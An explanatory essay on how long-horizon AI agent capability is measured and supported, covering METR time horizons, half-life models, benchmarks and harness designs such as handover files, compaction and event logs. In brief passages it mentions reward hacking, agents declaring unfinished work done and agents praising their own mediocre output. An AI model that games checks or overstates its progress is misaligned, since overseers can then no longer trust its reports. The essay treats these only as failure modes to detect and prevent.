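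Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first error, because the history is still correct. So it doesn't affect the success rate on tasks that a single error ruins. It matters when an agent can recover from mistakes, because it makes recovery less likely.

Prompting models to write out their reasoning before each answer didn't remove the effect. But Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words whose values a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

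Later work found a similar problem in reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it. Most of the models with downloadable weights lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one set of problems after seeing a single wrong solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points, and none on some sets. Telling the models that the solution was wrong generally didn't restore their accuracy. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that seven models with downloadable weights became more susceptible to mistakes in the context as the number of earlier mistakes grew.

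The difference between the tasks may explain why Sinha and colleagues saw no effect in the Qwen3 reasoning models. These models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier totals, so a wrong total had little chance to mislead them. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, asked models to examine a wrong solution to the problem they were solving. An agent on a long project is usually closer to Cheng and colleagues' setup, because it has to read and extend its own earlier work.

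### How benchmark designers count length

Benchmark papers often describe the steps a task requires but report the length of the runs agents produced. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 46 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing a figure from a scientific paper. It describes long-horizon work as hundreds of steps over tens of minutes to hours. The runs had a 90-minute limit and averaged 239 steps and 9.8 million tokens. Only 6.4% of them earned at least 95% of the available credit, so the averages mostly describe how long agents worked without finishing.

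The successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. The paper calls it "long-horizon by construction" because the tasks require many dependent steps and early errors can spread to later stages. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks of the 15 models, 48.1% at the same 95% threshold. It solved 22 tasks within 50 steps, so each of those tasks has an H* of at most 50 with the harness used in those runs.

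In the same results, observed length varied considerably with the agent. On tasks where agents had to work out a program's behaviour from examples and rebuild it, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 37 steps and GPT-5.6 Sol's took 67, although GPT-6 Astra also solved more of these tasks. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra; H* excludes such repetition.

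Other benchmarks choose more clearly between the two kinds of length. *UltraHorizon*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, describes the scale of its tasks by what agents actually did, which averaged more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens in the largest setting. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test for robots, comes closer to H*. It counts the successful skills in an expert's solution, excluding extra actions after a disturbance or a failure. A short task has 10 to 15 of these skills, and an extreme one has 66 to 90.

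### What H* leaves undecided

An expert's solution gives an upper bound on the number of actions a task needs, but a shorter solution may exist. Open-ended work may have no agreed solution to count from. At the start of a research project, nobody knows the minimum number of experiments it will need, and people may disagree about when the project is finished.

H* also depends on what the optimal agent knows at the start. Suppose a program contains a one-line error. An agent that knew where the error was could change the line and run a test, which gives an H* of 2. An agent that had to search for it might need 60 actions, even if it chose each one well. Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't specify which agent to use. This ambiguity matters most in tasks that consist mainly of finding something out. In UltraHorizon, for example, agents have to discover hidden rules, and an agent that already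 knew them could just state them.

Step size is another arbitrary choice. HORIZON's robot arms pick up a cube by moving to it, closing the gripper and moving up, which counts as three actions. In a benchmark with a single "pick up" skill, it would be one. Peng and colleagues point out that a single command can change hundreds of files, while finding one fault can take many turns. The harness partly determines which actions are available. If a harness gave the shopping agent a tool that found and bought a suitable product in one call, H* would drop from 8 to 1. H* is therefore independent of the agent only if everyone uses the same set of actions.

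The meaning of "99% per step" also depends on what counts as a step. A hundred steps at 99% have the same chance of success as ten larger steps at about 90.4%, so neither figure shows how reliable the agent is without a definition of a step.

Peng and colleagues suggest two further counts. Work exposure is the number of required stages that someone can check separately, and dependency depth is the number of stages on the longest required chain. Renaming 100 unrelated items has a work exposure of 100 and a dependency depth of 1. Both counts are 4 when someone changes a database's structure and then updates the storage code, the interface and the program that uses it. Dependency depth comes closer than H* to measuring what makes the 400-move puzzle difficult. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that both counts depend on how someone divides the task into stages.

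None of these counts measures how much an agent has to remember. The running-total task can continue for thousands of steps, but each step requires only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, the model they tested did better. A task with few actions can require much older information. An agent that orders groceries in eight actions might buy a food its user is allergic to, because the user mentioned the allergy a month earlier and nothing in the context records it.

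## Long horizon as hours of human work

METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as one action. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

The main argument for the measure is that it puts very different tasks on one scale. Training a small model and finding a security flaw have no natural unit of action in common, but METR can time a skilled person on both. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR as hoping for an "omnibenchmark" that could compare roughly any model on roughly any task. An hour of work is also easier to understand than a benchmark score of 62%, which means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls human time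 the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she works at METR. Like H*, a task's length in human time doesn't depend on the agent's context window.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time human experts took to complete a task strongly predicted whether models succeeded at it. METR found this plausible because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps. If that is right, the time a task takes a human indirectly measures how much coherence it requires of an agent.

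According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task must also be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, the job of translating 5,000 unrelated product descriptions, which overflowed a 200,000-token window fifty times, is a task of a few minutes done 5,000 times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

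### From timed experts to a success curve

To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. It asks them to work as quickly as possible and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, instead of the ordinary average of five. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, METR generally relies on an expert's or researcher's estimate.

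It then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for the model, and runs the agent on the main set, typically six to eight times per task. Each run either passes or fails. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

The next step is to fit a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, gives a formula that is equivalent to:

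P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and METR chooses h and β for each agent so that the curve fits the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, doubling a task's length from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as doubling it from four hours to eight.

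The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. METR doesn't measure this horizon separately, so results on very easy or very hard tasks can change it by changing the slope of the whole curve.

Many tasks resemble one another, so METR gives them less weight. Sixteen tasks from one family together count as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve to each sample.

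### The estimates for 2023 to 2026

METR's estimates in the first half of 2026 used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original suite, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. However, METR has measured human times for only five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

Changing the tasks moved some horizons considerably, as METR's comparison shows.

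| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, new suite | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

On the new suite, the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 107 to 161 days, compared with every 165 days on the original suite. Counting only models since 2024, the doubling time on the new suite is 89 days. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

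These figures predate March 2026, when METR removed a term from its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says she doesn't take the specific number literally.

METR's own checks justify her caution. When it left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR considers the scores legitimate. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the agent's record, but its 50% horizon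 dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the few failures on easy tasks. A version of the statistical model with the same slope for every agent best predicted results on unseen task families, and it implies a horizon of a little over eight hours.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. A task listed at 12 hours could easily take 3 hours or 48. The longest tasks in a noisy list are probably overestimates, so METR thinks this error inflates the best models' horizons, perhaps by around 30%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction, because tasks look shorter than they are when failed human attempts are left out. Including them raised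 the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's horizon, unless METR systematically had stronger experts on its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test with the public data.

METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its page in April 2026 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. When it added Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no estimate at that point. METR says it has limited capacity, prioritizes evaluations that inform risk assessments and publishes only estimates it can stand behind, so a missing estimate is not evidence that a model is weak.

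In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the two doubling times METR had found with the earlier task suite.

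### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline of success with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. The calculation is the same as for errors compounding over actions, but it counts minutes of human work instead. Forethought's web version of the paper points out that, if the failure rate is constant, an agent halfway through a task is as likely to get through the next hour as one that has just begun.

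To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8:

t/h = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply only about 1 hour 10 minutes, or 0.1 of the 50% horizon. Noisy task lengths explain part of the discrepancy because they make the curve too shallow. METR's rough correction for this noise gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17, which is still about half of what a constant failure rate predicts.

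Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him. Hamilton used a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written in terms of the half-life as:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found that k clustered around 0.6 and was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

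| Task length in human time | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 93% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |

So the half-life model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. It is still a useful first approximation, but it predicts that such an agent would fail one in five four-hour jobs, when the actual rate would be about one in three.

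The failure rate can decline even if agents don't become steadier as they work. METR's data show whether an agent passed tasks of different lengths, but not when a run went wrong. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on one kind of task and 100 hours on another, and the suite contains equal numbers of each. It completes 75% of the one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to that result would predict 5% success at ten hours, but the agent completes 47%, almost all of them tasks of the kind with the 100-hour half-life. The overall failure rate seems to decline, although it is constant for each kind of task.

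Something similar probably happens in METR's suite. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do as well as how often it makes mistakes.

In Hamilton's analysis, newer models fail less at every task length, but k has barely changed, so the growth in horizons isn't evidence of an improvement specific to long work. For people, k is about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

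The choice of curve matters most where reliability has to be high. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the measure's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%.

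### Human hours and the agent's own time

A 12-hour horizon refers to work that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work. The January note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They write code more quickly and take fewer actions, since they have less to look up and often produce in one attempt what a programmer would build up gradually.

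Human hours therefore can't be converted into actions or tokens. Suppose an expert spends eight hours learning an unfamiliar file format and writing a program to read it. An agent that already knows the format might finish in 60 steps, which would fill about half of a 200,000-token window at the step size assumed earlier. If each step took 30 seconds, the run would last half an hour. The agent would complete a full day of human work in one session, without needing summaries or notes.

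This weakens human time as a measure of coherence. The expert spent most of the eight hours acquiring knowledge the agent already had, so the agent's success shows little about whether it could follow a plan through eight hours of decisions. METR itself describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. Harder tasks tend to take longer, but a model can extend its horizon by knowing more, making fewer mistakes or staying coherent for longer, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these.

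A tenfold increase in human time doesn't always make tasks harder for agents by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

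### Reliability, context and domain

METR warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily take over every job of up to eight hours. The agent would fail half of its attempts at the longest of these jobs, and according to the January note, some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take someone with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might finish the same task much sooner.

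The horizon in hours also applies only to the kinds of work in the suite. METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. The January note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours, and the note's author says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

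METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and a program can score them, so they resemble the exercises companies use to train their models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, the November update added tasks that require judgement. In the view of METR's staff, none of the evaluations that models designed were useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

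*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons METR-style measurements would suggest for the same models. At 80% success, the suggested horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the suggested horizons from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's own tests of those models, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But OpenAI has also reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

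For horizons of months or years, the definition becomes unclear. Most projects of that length involve colleagues and a manager who gives feedback, but the suite described in the January note has no tasks in which an agent exchanges several messages with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can do one person's job on a three-year project under the usual supervision, or that it can do the whole project alone.

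## Long horizon as something the model and its harness do together

A company can finish a three-year project even if everyone who started it has left, as long as they leave plans, records and unfinished work that their successors can use. There is a similar case for treating a model and its harness as one long-horizon agent. The model starts each session with no memory of the last, but a series of sessions can behave like a single worker if each leaves what the next needs to continue.

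A model without a harness makes only one call, so any claim about how long a model stays coherent must also specify the harness. METR chooses a harness for each model before measuring its time horizon. If an agent at step 5,000 still follows a decision from step 12, the harness must have kept that decision available and the model must have used it. A report from the United Nations University concludes that capability is best understood as a property of the model and harness together, because a strong model can do badly at long tasks when it lacks structured memory and a way to recover from interruptions.

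### One decision process

*Towards Long-Horizon Agents* describes long-horizon agency as a "harness-coupled decision process". SourcePulse gives the formula from the reading list that accompanies the survey:

Agent = π ⊕ H

Here π is the policy, meaning the model regarded as a rule for choosing the next action, H is the harness, and ⊕ means that the two work as one system. *ClawGym II* (2026), which studies how to train models inside existing harnesses, writes out the harness's part in each step:

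(W(t+1), o(t+1), c(t+1)) = H(W(t), c(t), a(t))

W is the workspace, such as a folder of program files, c is the context that the harness maintains, a is the model's action, and o is the part of the result that the model sees. In the simplest agent loop, H runs the tool and appends its output to the context, but most working harnesses do more. Suppose the model runs a program's tests and they print 30,000 tokens. One harness might append all of it, while another saves the output to a file and returns only the last fifty lines and the file's name. The model took the same action in both cases, but it will read different text on the next call and may then act differently. After a few hundred steps, the two runs could have little in common. *ClawGym II* therefore treats the course of a run as something the model and harness produce together.

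The survey also describes a "co-evolution" of the harness and the training of the model, so work can move from one to the other. For example, engineers can build a harness that requires a test before every saved change, or they can train the model to test without being told. If the work moves from the harness to the model, the agent behaves almost the same, so a description of the whole system can stay as it was, while a description of the model alone would have to include a new ability.

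### Anthropic's coding harness in three sessions

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a harness for building web applications over many sessions. The test request was to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat website. With only a one-line request and compaction, which replaces older text with a summary, Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of a production-quality application, even though compaction should in theory have let it work for as long as necessary. It tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context with a feature half finished and undocumented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see how much already existed and declare the job done.

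Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. To solve the problem, Anthropic gave the sessions a fixed handover procedure.

The first session has its own prompt and sets up the project for later sessions. The agent writes a progress file, a list of features and a script that starts the application, then makes the first commit in Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a project. The feature list expands the user's request into more than 200 testable items, all initially marked as failing. One is "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", which has five steps for checking it. The last step is to see whether the conversation appears in the sidebar.

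The second session begins with an empty context. The agent reads the progress file, the Git history and the feature list, starts the application with the script and confirms that the basic functions work. It then picks one failing feature, such as the new-chat button, and writes the code for it. According to a case study by ZenML, a company that makes tools for machine-learning engineers, the agent tests its work in a real browser, which it controls through a program called Puppeteer. It goes through the five steps as a user would and marks the feature as passing only if they all succeed. Finally, it commits the code and records in the progress file what it did and what remains.

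The agent starts the third session with no memory of the second. It reads in the files that the button works and that, for instance, search comes next. If the opening check shows that the button now creates two conversations instead of one, the agent can find the latest change in the Git history and either repair it or return to the earlier version before starting on search. It then builds, tests, commits and updates the notes as before. The sessions continue until no feature is marked as failing, and the commits may well look like the work of one methodical developer.

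Each part of the procedure prevents a particular failure. The table draws on Anthropic's account and a guide by the coding school JR Academy, which adds the check at the start of each session.

| Part of the harness | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Feature list, with everything marked as failing | A later session sees a lot of working code and declares the project finished |
| One feature at a time | The context runs out with several features half built |
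| Progress file and Git history | A new session rereads the code and guesses what its predecessor was doing |
| Setup script | Each session has to work out again how to start the application |
| Check at the start of a session | New code hides a fault that was already there |
| Test of the whole feature before marking it as passing | Separate pieces of code pass their tests, but the feature fails for a user |
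| Commit of working code at the end | The next session inherits a broken application and has no good version to return to |

The procedure relies heavily on the first session, because later sessions use its feature list to define what finished means and have no reason to notice anything it leaves out. Anthropic described a successor in March 2026 that divides the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, but it leaves out most technical details, since a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. The evaluator is separate because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done, which came to 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making program. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026)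 similarly keeps the record of the task's state separate from the agent that does the work, and has each change to the record audited independently.

### Five ways to carry information forward

Harnesses can keep a task going beyond one context window by compacting, resetting or trimming the context, or by keeping notes in files or an event log. Most use more than one of these methods.

| Mechanism | What it keeps | Who chooses | Whether the agent can recover the rest |
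|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary, sometimes with the latest turns word for word | The model that writes the summary, guided by a prompt | Only if the harness stored the original messages |
| Context reset | A written handover and the project's files | The outgoing agent, guided by the harness's instructions | Only from files, version history or a stored log |
| Trimming | Everything except old tool results | A fixed rule that the developer sets | Usually, by running the tool again or from the application's own copy |
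| Notes in files | Whatever the agent wrote down | The agent, as it works | Only if something else also recorded it |
| Event log | Every recorded event, in order | Nobody when recording; the harness or the model when reading | Yes, if it knows where to look |

Trimming changes the context least. By default, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the interface removes the oldest tool results once the input exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent. It replaces each removed result with a placeholder, and the model can still see which tool it called. Suppose standing instructions take up 20,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500, of which 1,200 are the tool's result. The context reaches 101,000 tokens at step 54, which passes the threshold, and removing 51 results reduces it to about 40,000, plus the placeholders. The application still holds the complete history, and the agent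 can often repeat a call, although a file or web page may have changed by then. After trimming, the provider has to process and cache the shortened text again, so developers can set a minimum amount to remove that makes the extra processing worthwhile.

Compaction shortens the context much further. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens becomes a summary of 2,000 to 3,000. The default prompt tells the model to record the task, its current state, important discoveries, which approaches failed and why, next steps and anything else worth preserving, such as the user's preferences. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the application can decide when to summarise or leave it to a token threshold, keep the last few turns word for word, and have the summary written in the background while the agent continues.

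OpenAI's version gives developers less to inspect because it returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read. A developer couldn't simply open it to check whether it still mentions the licence problem with a rejected charting library.

Two additions make compaction safer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, compacts the context by default when it reaches 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* explains that if the agent has a place to keep notes, Inspect first warns it to save what matters. The engineering blog Irrational Exuberance describes a harness that saves the old context as a file, which the agent can search for anything the summary left out.

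A context reset clears the context window and starts a fresh agent from a written handover. Anthropic adopted resets because compaction alone didn't stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early near its context limit. Resets take extra time and tokens, and the new agent depends entirely on the handover, so Anthropic dropped them when Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem. Some forms of compaction replace the whole history with a summary, which leaves the model in much the same position as an agent starting from a short handover.

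Notes differ in that the agent writes them while it still has the full information in its context. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder in which it can create, read, change and delete files. Claude requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out in its own storage. The interface automatically adds an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context could be reset at any moment. If the agent overwrites or deletes a note, the earlier version survives only if something like Git has kept it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code reads both standing instructions that people write in a file called CLAUDE.md and notes that Claude has made from its user's corrections.

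Good notes record what the finished work can't show. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. The agent worked for a few days with occasional guidance, and its results came within 1% of an established program's. Its progress file served as lab notes. A typical entry might record that one method of solving the equations had failed, why it was unsuitable and which method replaced it. The code would show the new method but not why the agent had abandoned the old one, and Mishra-Sharma warns that without such entries later sessions will retry failed methods. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept running counts in its notes without anyone telling it how to organise them. One note recorded that it had been training in the same place for 1,234 steps and that Pikachu had gained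 eight of the ten levels it was aiming for. After each reset, the agent read its notes and continued.

In Anthropic's own tests of search agents in September 2025, trimming alone improved performance by 29%, and trimming and notes together improved it by 39%.

With an event log, the harness records events as they happen, and the agent or the harness selects what matters when a later step needs it. The log still contains only the events its designers chose to record. For example, the log in GitHub's software kit for its Copilot agent stores complete messages and tool results and replays them when a session resumes, but it leaves out the fragments of text that appear on screen while the model is still writing.

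### Managed Agents and recovery from a crash

The event log also protects a long task from failures unrelated to the context window. In April 2026, Anthropic described how it had redesigned Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks on the company's own computers. At first, the log, the harness and the workspace shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers could find the cause only by opening it up, which they usually couldn't do because it often held a customer's data.

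The redesign separates the three parts. The event log is in durable storage. The harness, which calls Claude and passes on its tool calls, holds no data that must be preserved. The workspace, where Claude runs code and edits files, is a tool that the harness calls like any other.

Suppose the harness crashes after event 4,812 of a database upgrade:

1. Up to that point, the harness has written each event to the log with a command called emitEvent.
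2. The service starts a new harness with the command wake and the session's identifier.
3. The new harness retrieves the log with getSession.
4. It assembles a context from the log and calls the model, which continues from event 4,812.

The crash makes no difference to the model as long as the new harness sends it the same text.

If the container with the workspace fails instead, the harness reports this to Claude as a failed tool call. If Claude decides to try again, the service sets up a new container from a standard recipe, which can include a fresh copy of the project's code. Edits that existed only in the old container would presumably be lost, so even an agent with a complete log has reason to commit its work regularly.

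If the harness crashes after a tool has acted but before the result is logged, the new harness can't tell from the log whether the action took place. Repeating the action is harmless if it only reads a file, but it could mean making a payment twice. UNU includes repeated actions after an interruption among the practical failures that have shaped harness design.

Keeping the log separate from the context also makes it possible to correct a bad decision about what to show the model. With a command called getEvents, an agent can reread the events just before a particular moment, or the background to an action before taking it. Anthropic let the harness manage the context because it couldn't predict what future models would need. A developer can therefore change how the harness summarises without losing anything from the log.

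But a complete record doesn't make an agent coherent. Nijkamp and colleagues write that established crash-recovery methods keep a record that outlasts the process but have "no notion of what to keep". When the log is longer than the context window, something still has to select what matters for the next step.

### InfiAgent and a context that never grows

Most harnesses let the context grow and shorten it when it gets too long. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, build a new one at every step. The agent's lasting state is a folder of files, F, which changes with each action:

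F(t+1) = update(F(t), a(t))

The context for the next call comes from a snapshot of that folder and the last k actions, where k is typically 10:

c(t) = g(F(t), a(t−k), …, a(t−1))

At step 500, the model receives the snapshot and actions 490 to 499. What it did at step 12 can affect its next decision only through what it left in the files. The context should therefore not be longer at step 5,000 than at step 50. The agent keeps long documents out of the context by sending its questions about a paper to a separate model call, which reads the paper and returns only the answer.

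Yu and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a list of 80 scientific papers to read, summarise and rate for relevance, which took hundreds of steps. They counted how many papers had a summary with at least one statement based on the paper's content. For comparison, they ran the same models with a compressed history in place of the files.

| Model | Average papers covered with files | Average with compressed history |
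|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 21.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 27.7 |

The small GPT-OSS model, using files, covered more than twice as many papers as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did without them, though it covered only 15 in its worst run. Claude Code, also with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 29.1 papers and ranged from 11 to 80. Runs that fell short typically stopped early, skipped papers or wrote summaries that did little more than restate the title.

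These differences are large, but the task suits files unusually well. The papers don't depend on one another, so the agent mainly has to know which ones it has finished, as with the 5,000 unrelated product descriptions. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the summaries beyond a minimum. The result shows that files can stop an agent from losing its place in a long list, but it offers little evidence about whether an agent would stick to an early design decision hundreds of steps later.

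The equations also leave the hardest choice to g, which is what to omit from the snapshot. The folder can grow without limit but the snapshot can't, so a large enough project won't fit in full. Yu and colleagues write that the system, unlike one that relies on summaries, discards nothing from its stored state. That holds only for information the agent wrote to a file and didn't later change or delete. They also acknowledge that a false statement in a file can mislead every later step that reads it, particularly with smaller models.

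### How much the harness may do

A programmer could probably match InfiAgent's best score with ten lines of code that send each paper to a model in turn and save the summary. Given a longer list, the same code would cover 8,000 papers or 80,000. The model would only ever summarise one paper at a time, yet the combined system would work for weeks without losing its place. Yu and colleagues mention MAKER, a system that can run almost endlessly in highly structured domains by breaking the task into tiny pieces for specialised agents. At the extreme, a harness could contain a complete plan with every decision made and leave the model only to fill in the occasional word. If anything outside the model counts, almost any model can be called long-horizon, and the term no longer distinguishes one model from another.

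Defenders of the system view can accept this and insist that "long-horizon" describes only a model and harness together. Calling GPT-6 Astra long-horizon without naming the harness would then be incomplete, like giving an engine's range without the size of the fuel tank. This position is consistent, but it makes the term much less useful. A company choosing between two models wants to know which will stay coherent for longer in its own harness, and it can't learn that from results obtained in two different harnesses.

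Another option is to limit what the harness may contribute. *Harness Annealing* (2026), which trains models to manage with less outside control, arranges harnesses in four layers. The first provides tools, the second adds memory and a record of progress, the third adds a prescribed workflow, and the fourth adds a check before the agent may finish. One could let the harness run tools and store and return text, as in the first two layers, but require the model to decide what to do next. That would exclude the ten-line program, which chooses the next paper itself. It would also exclude the part of Anthropic's coding harness that tells the agent to build one feature at a time and test it before marking it as passing, because engineers wrote that routine, even though the model wrote the list of features.

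A more workable restriction is that the harness mustn't contain a plan for the particular task. The ten-line program fails this test because its author already knew that the job consisted of separate papers. Anthropic's coding harness passes because the same instructions work for a chat website or a game editor, and the model has to work out what each one requires. But generality is a matter of degree. A harness for web applications includes much of its designers' knowledge about how to build them, and someone could write a narrower one for chat websites alone.

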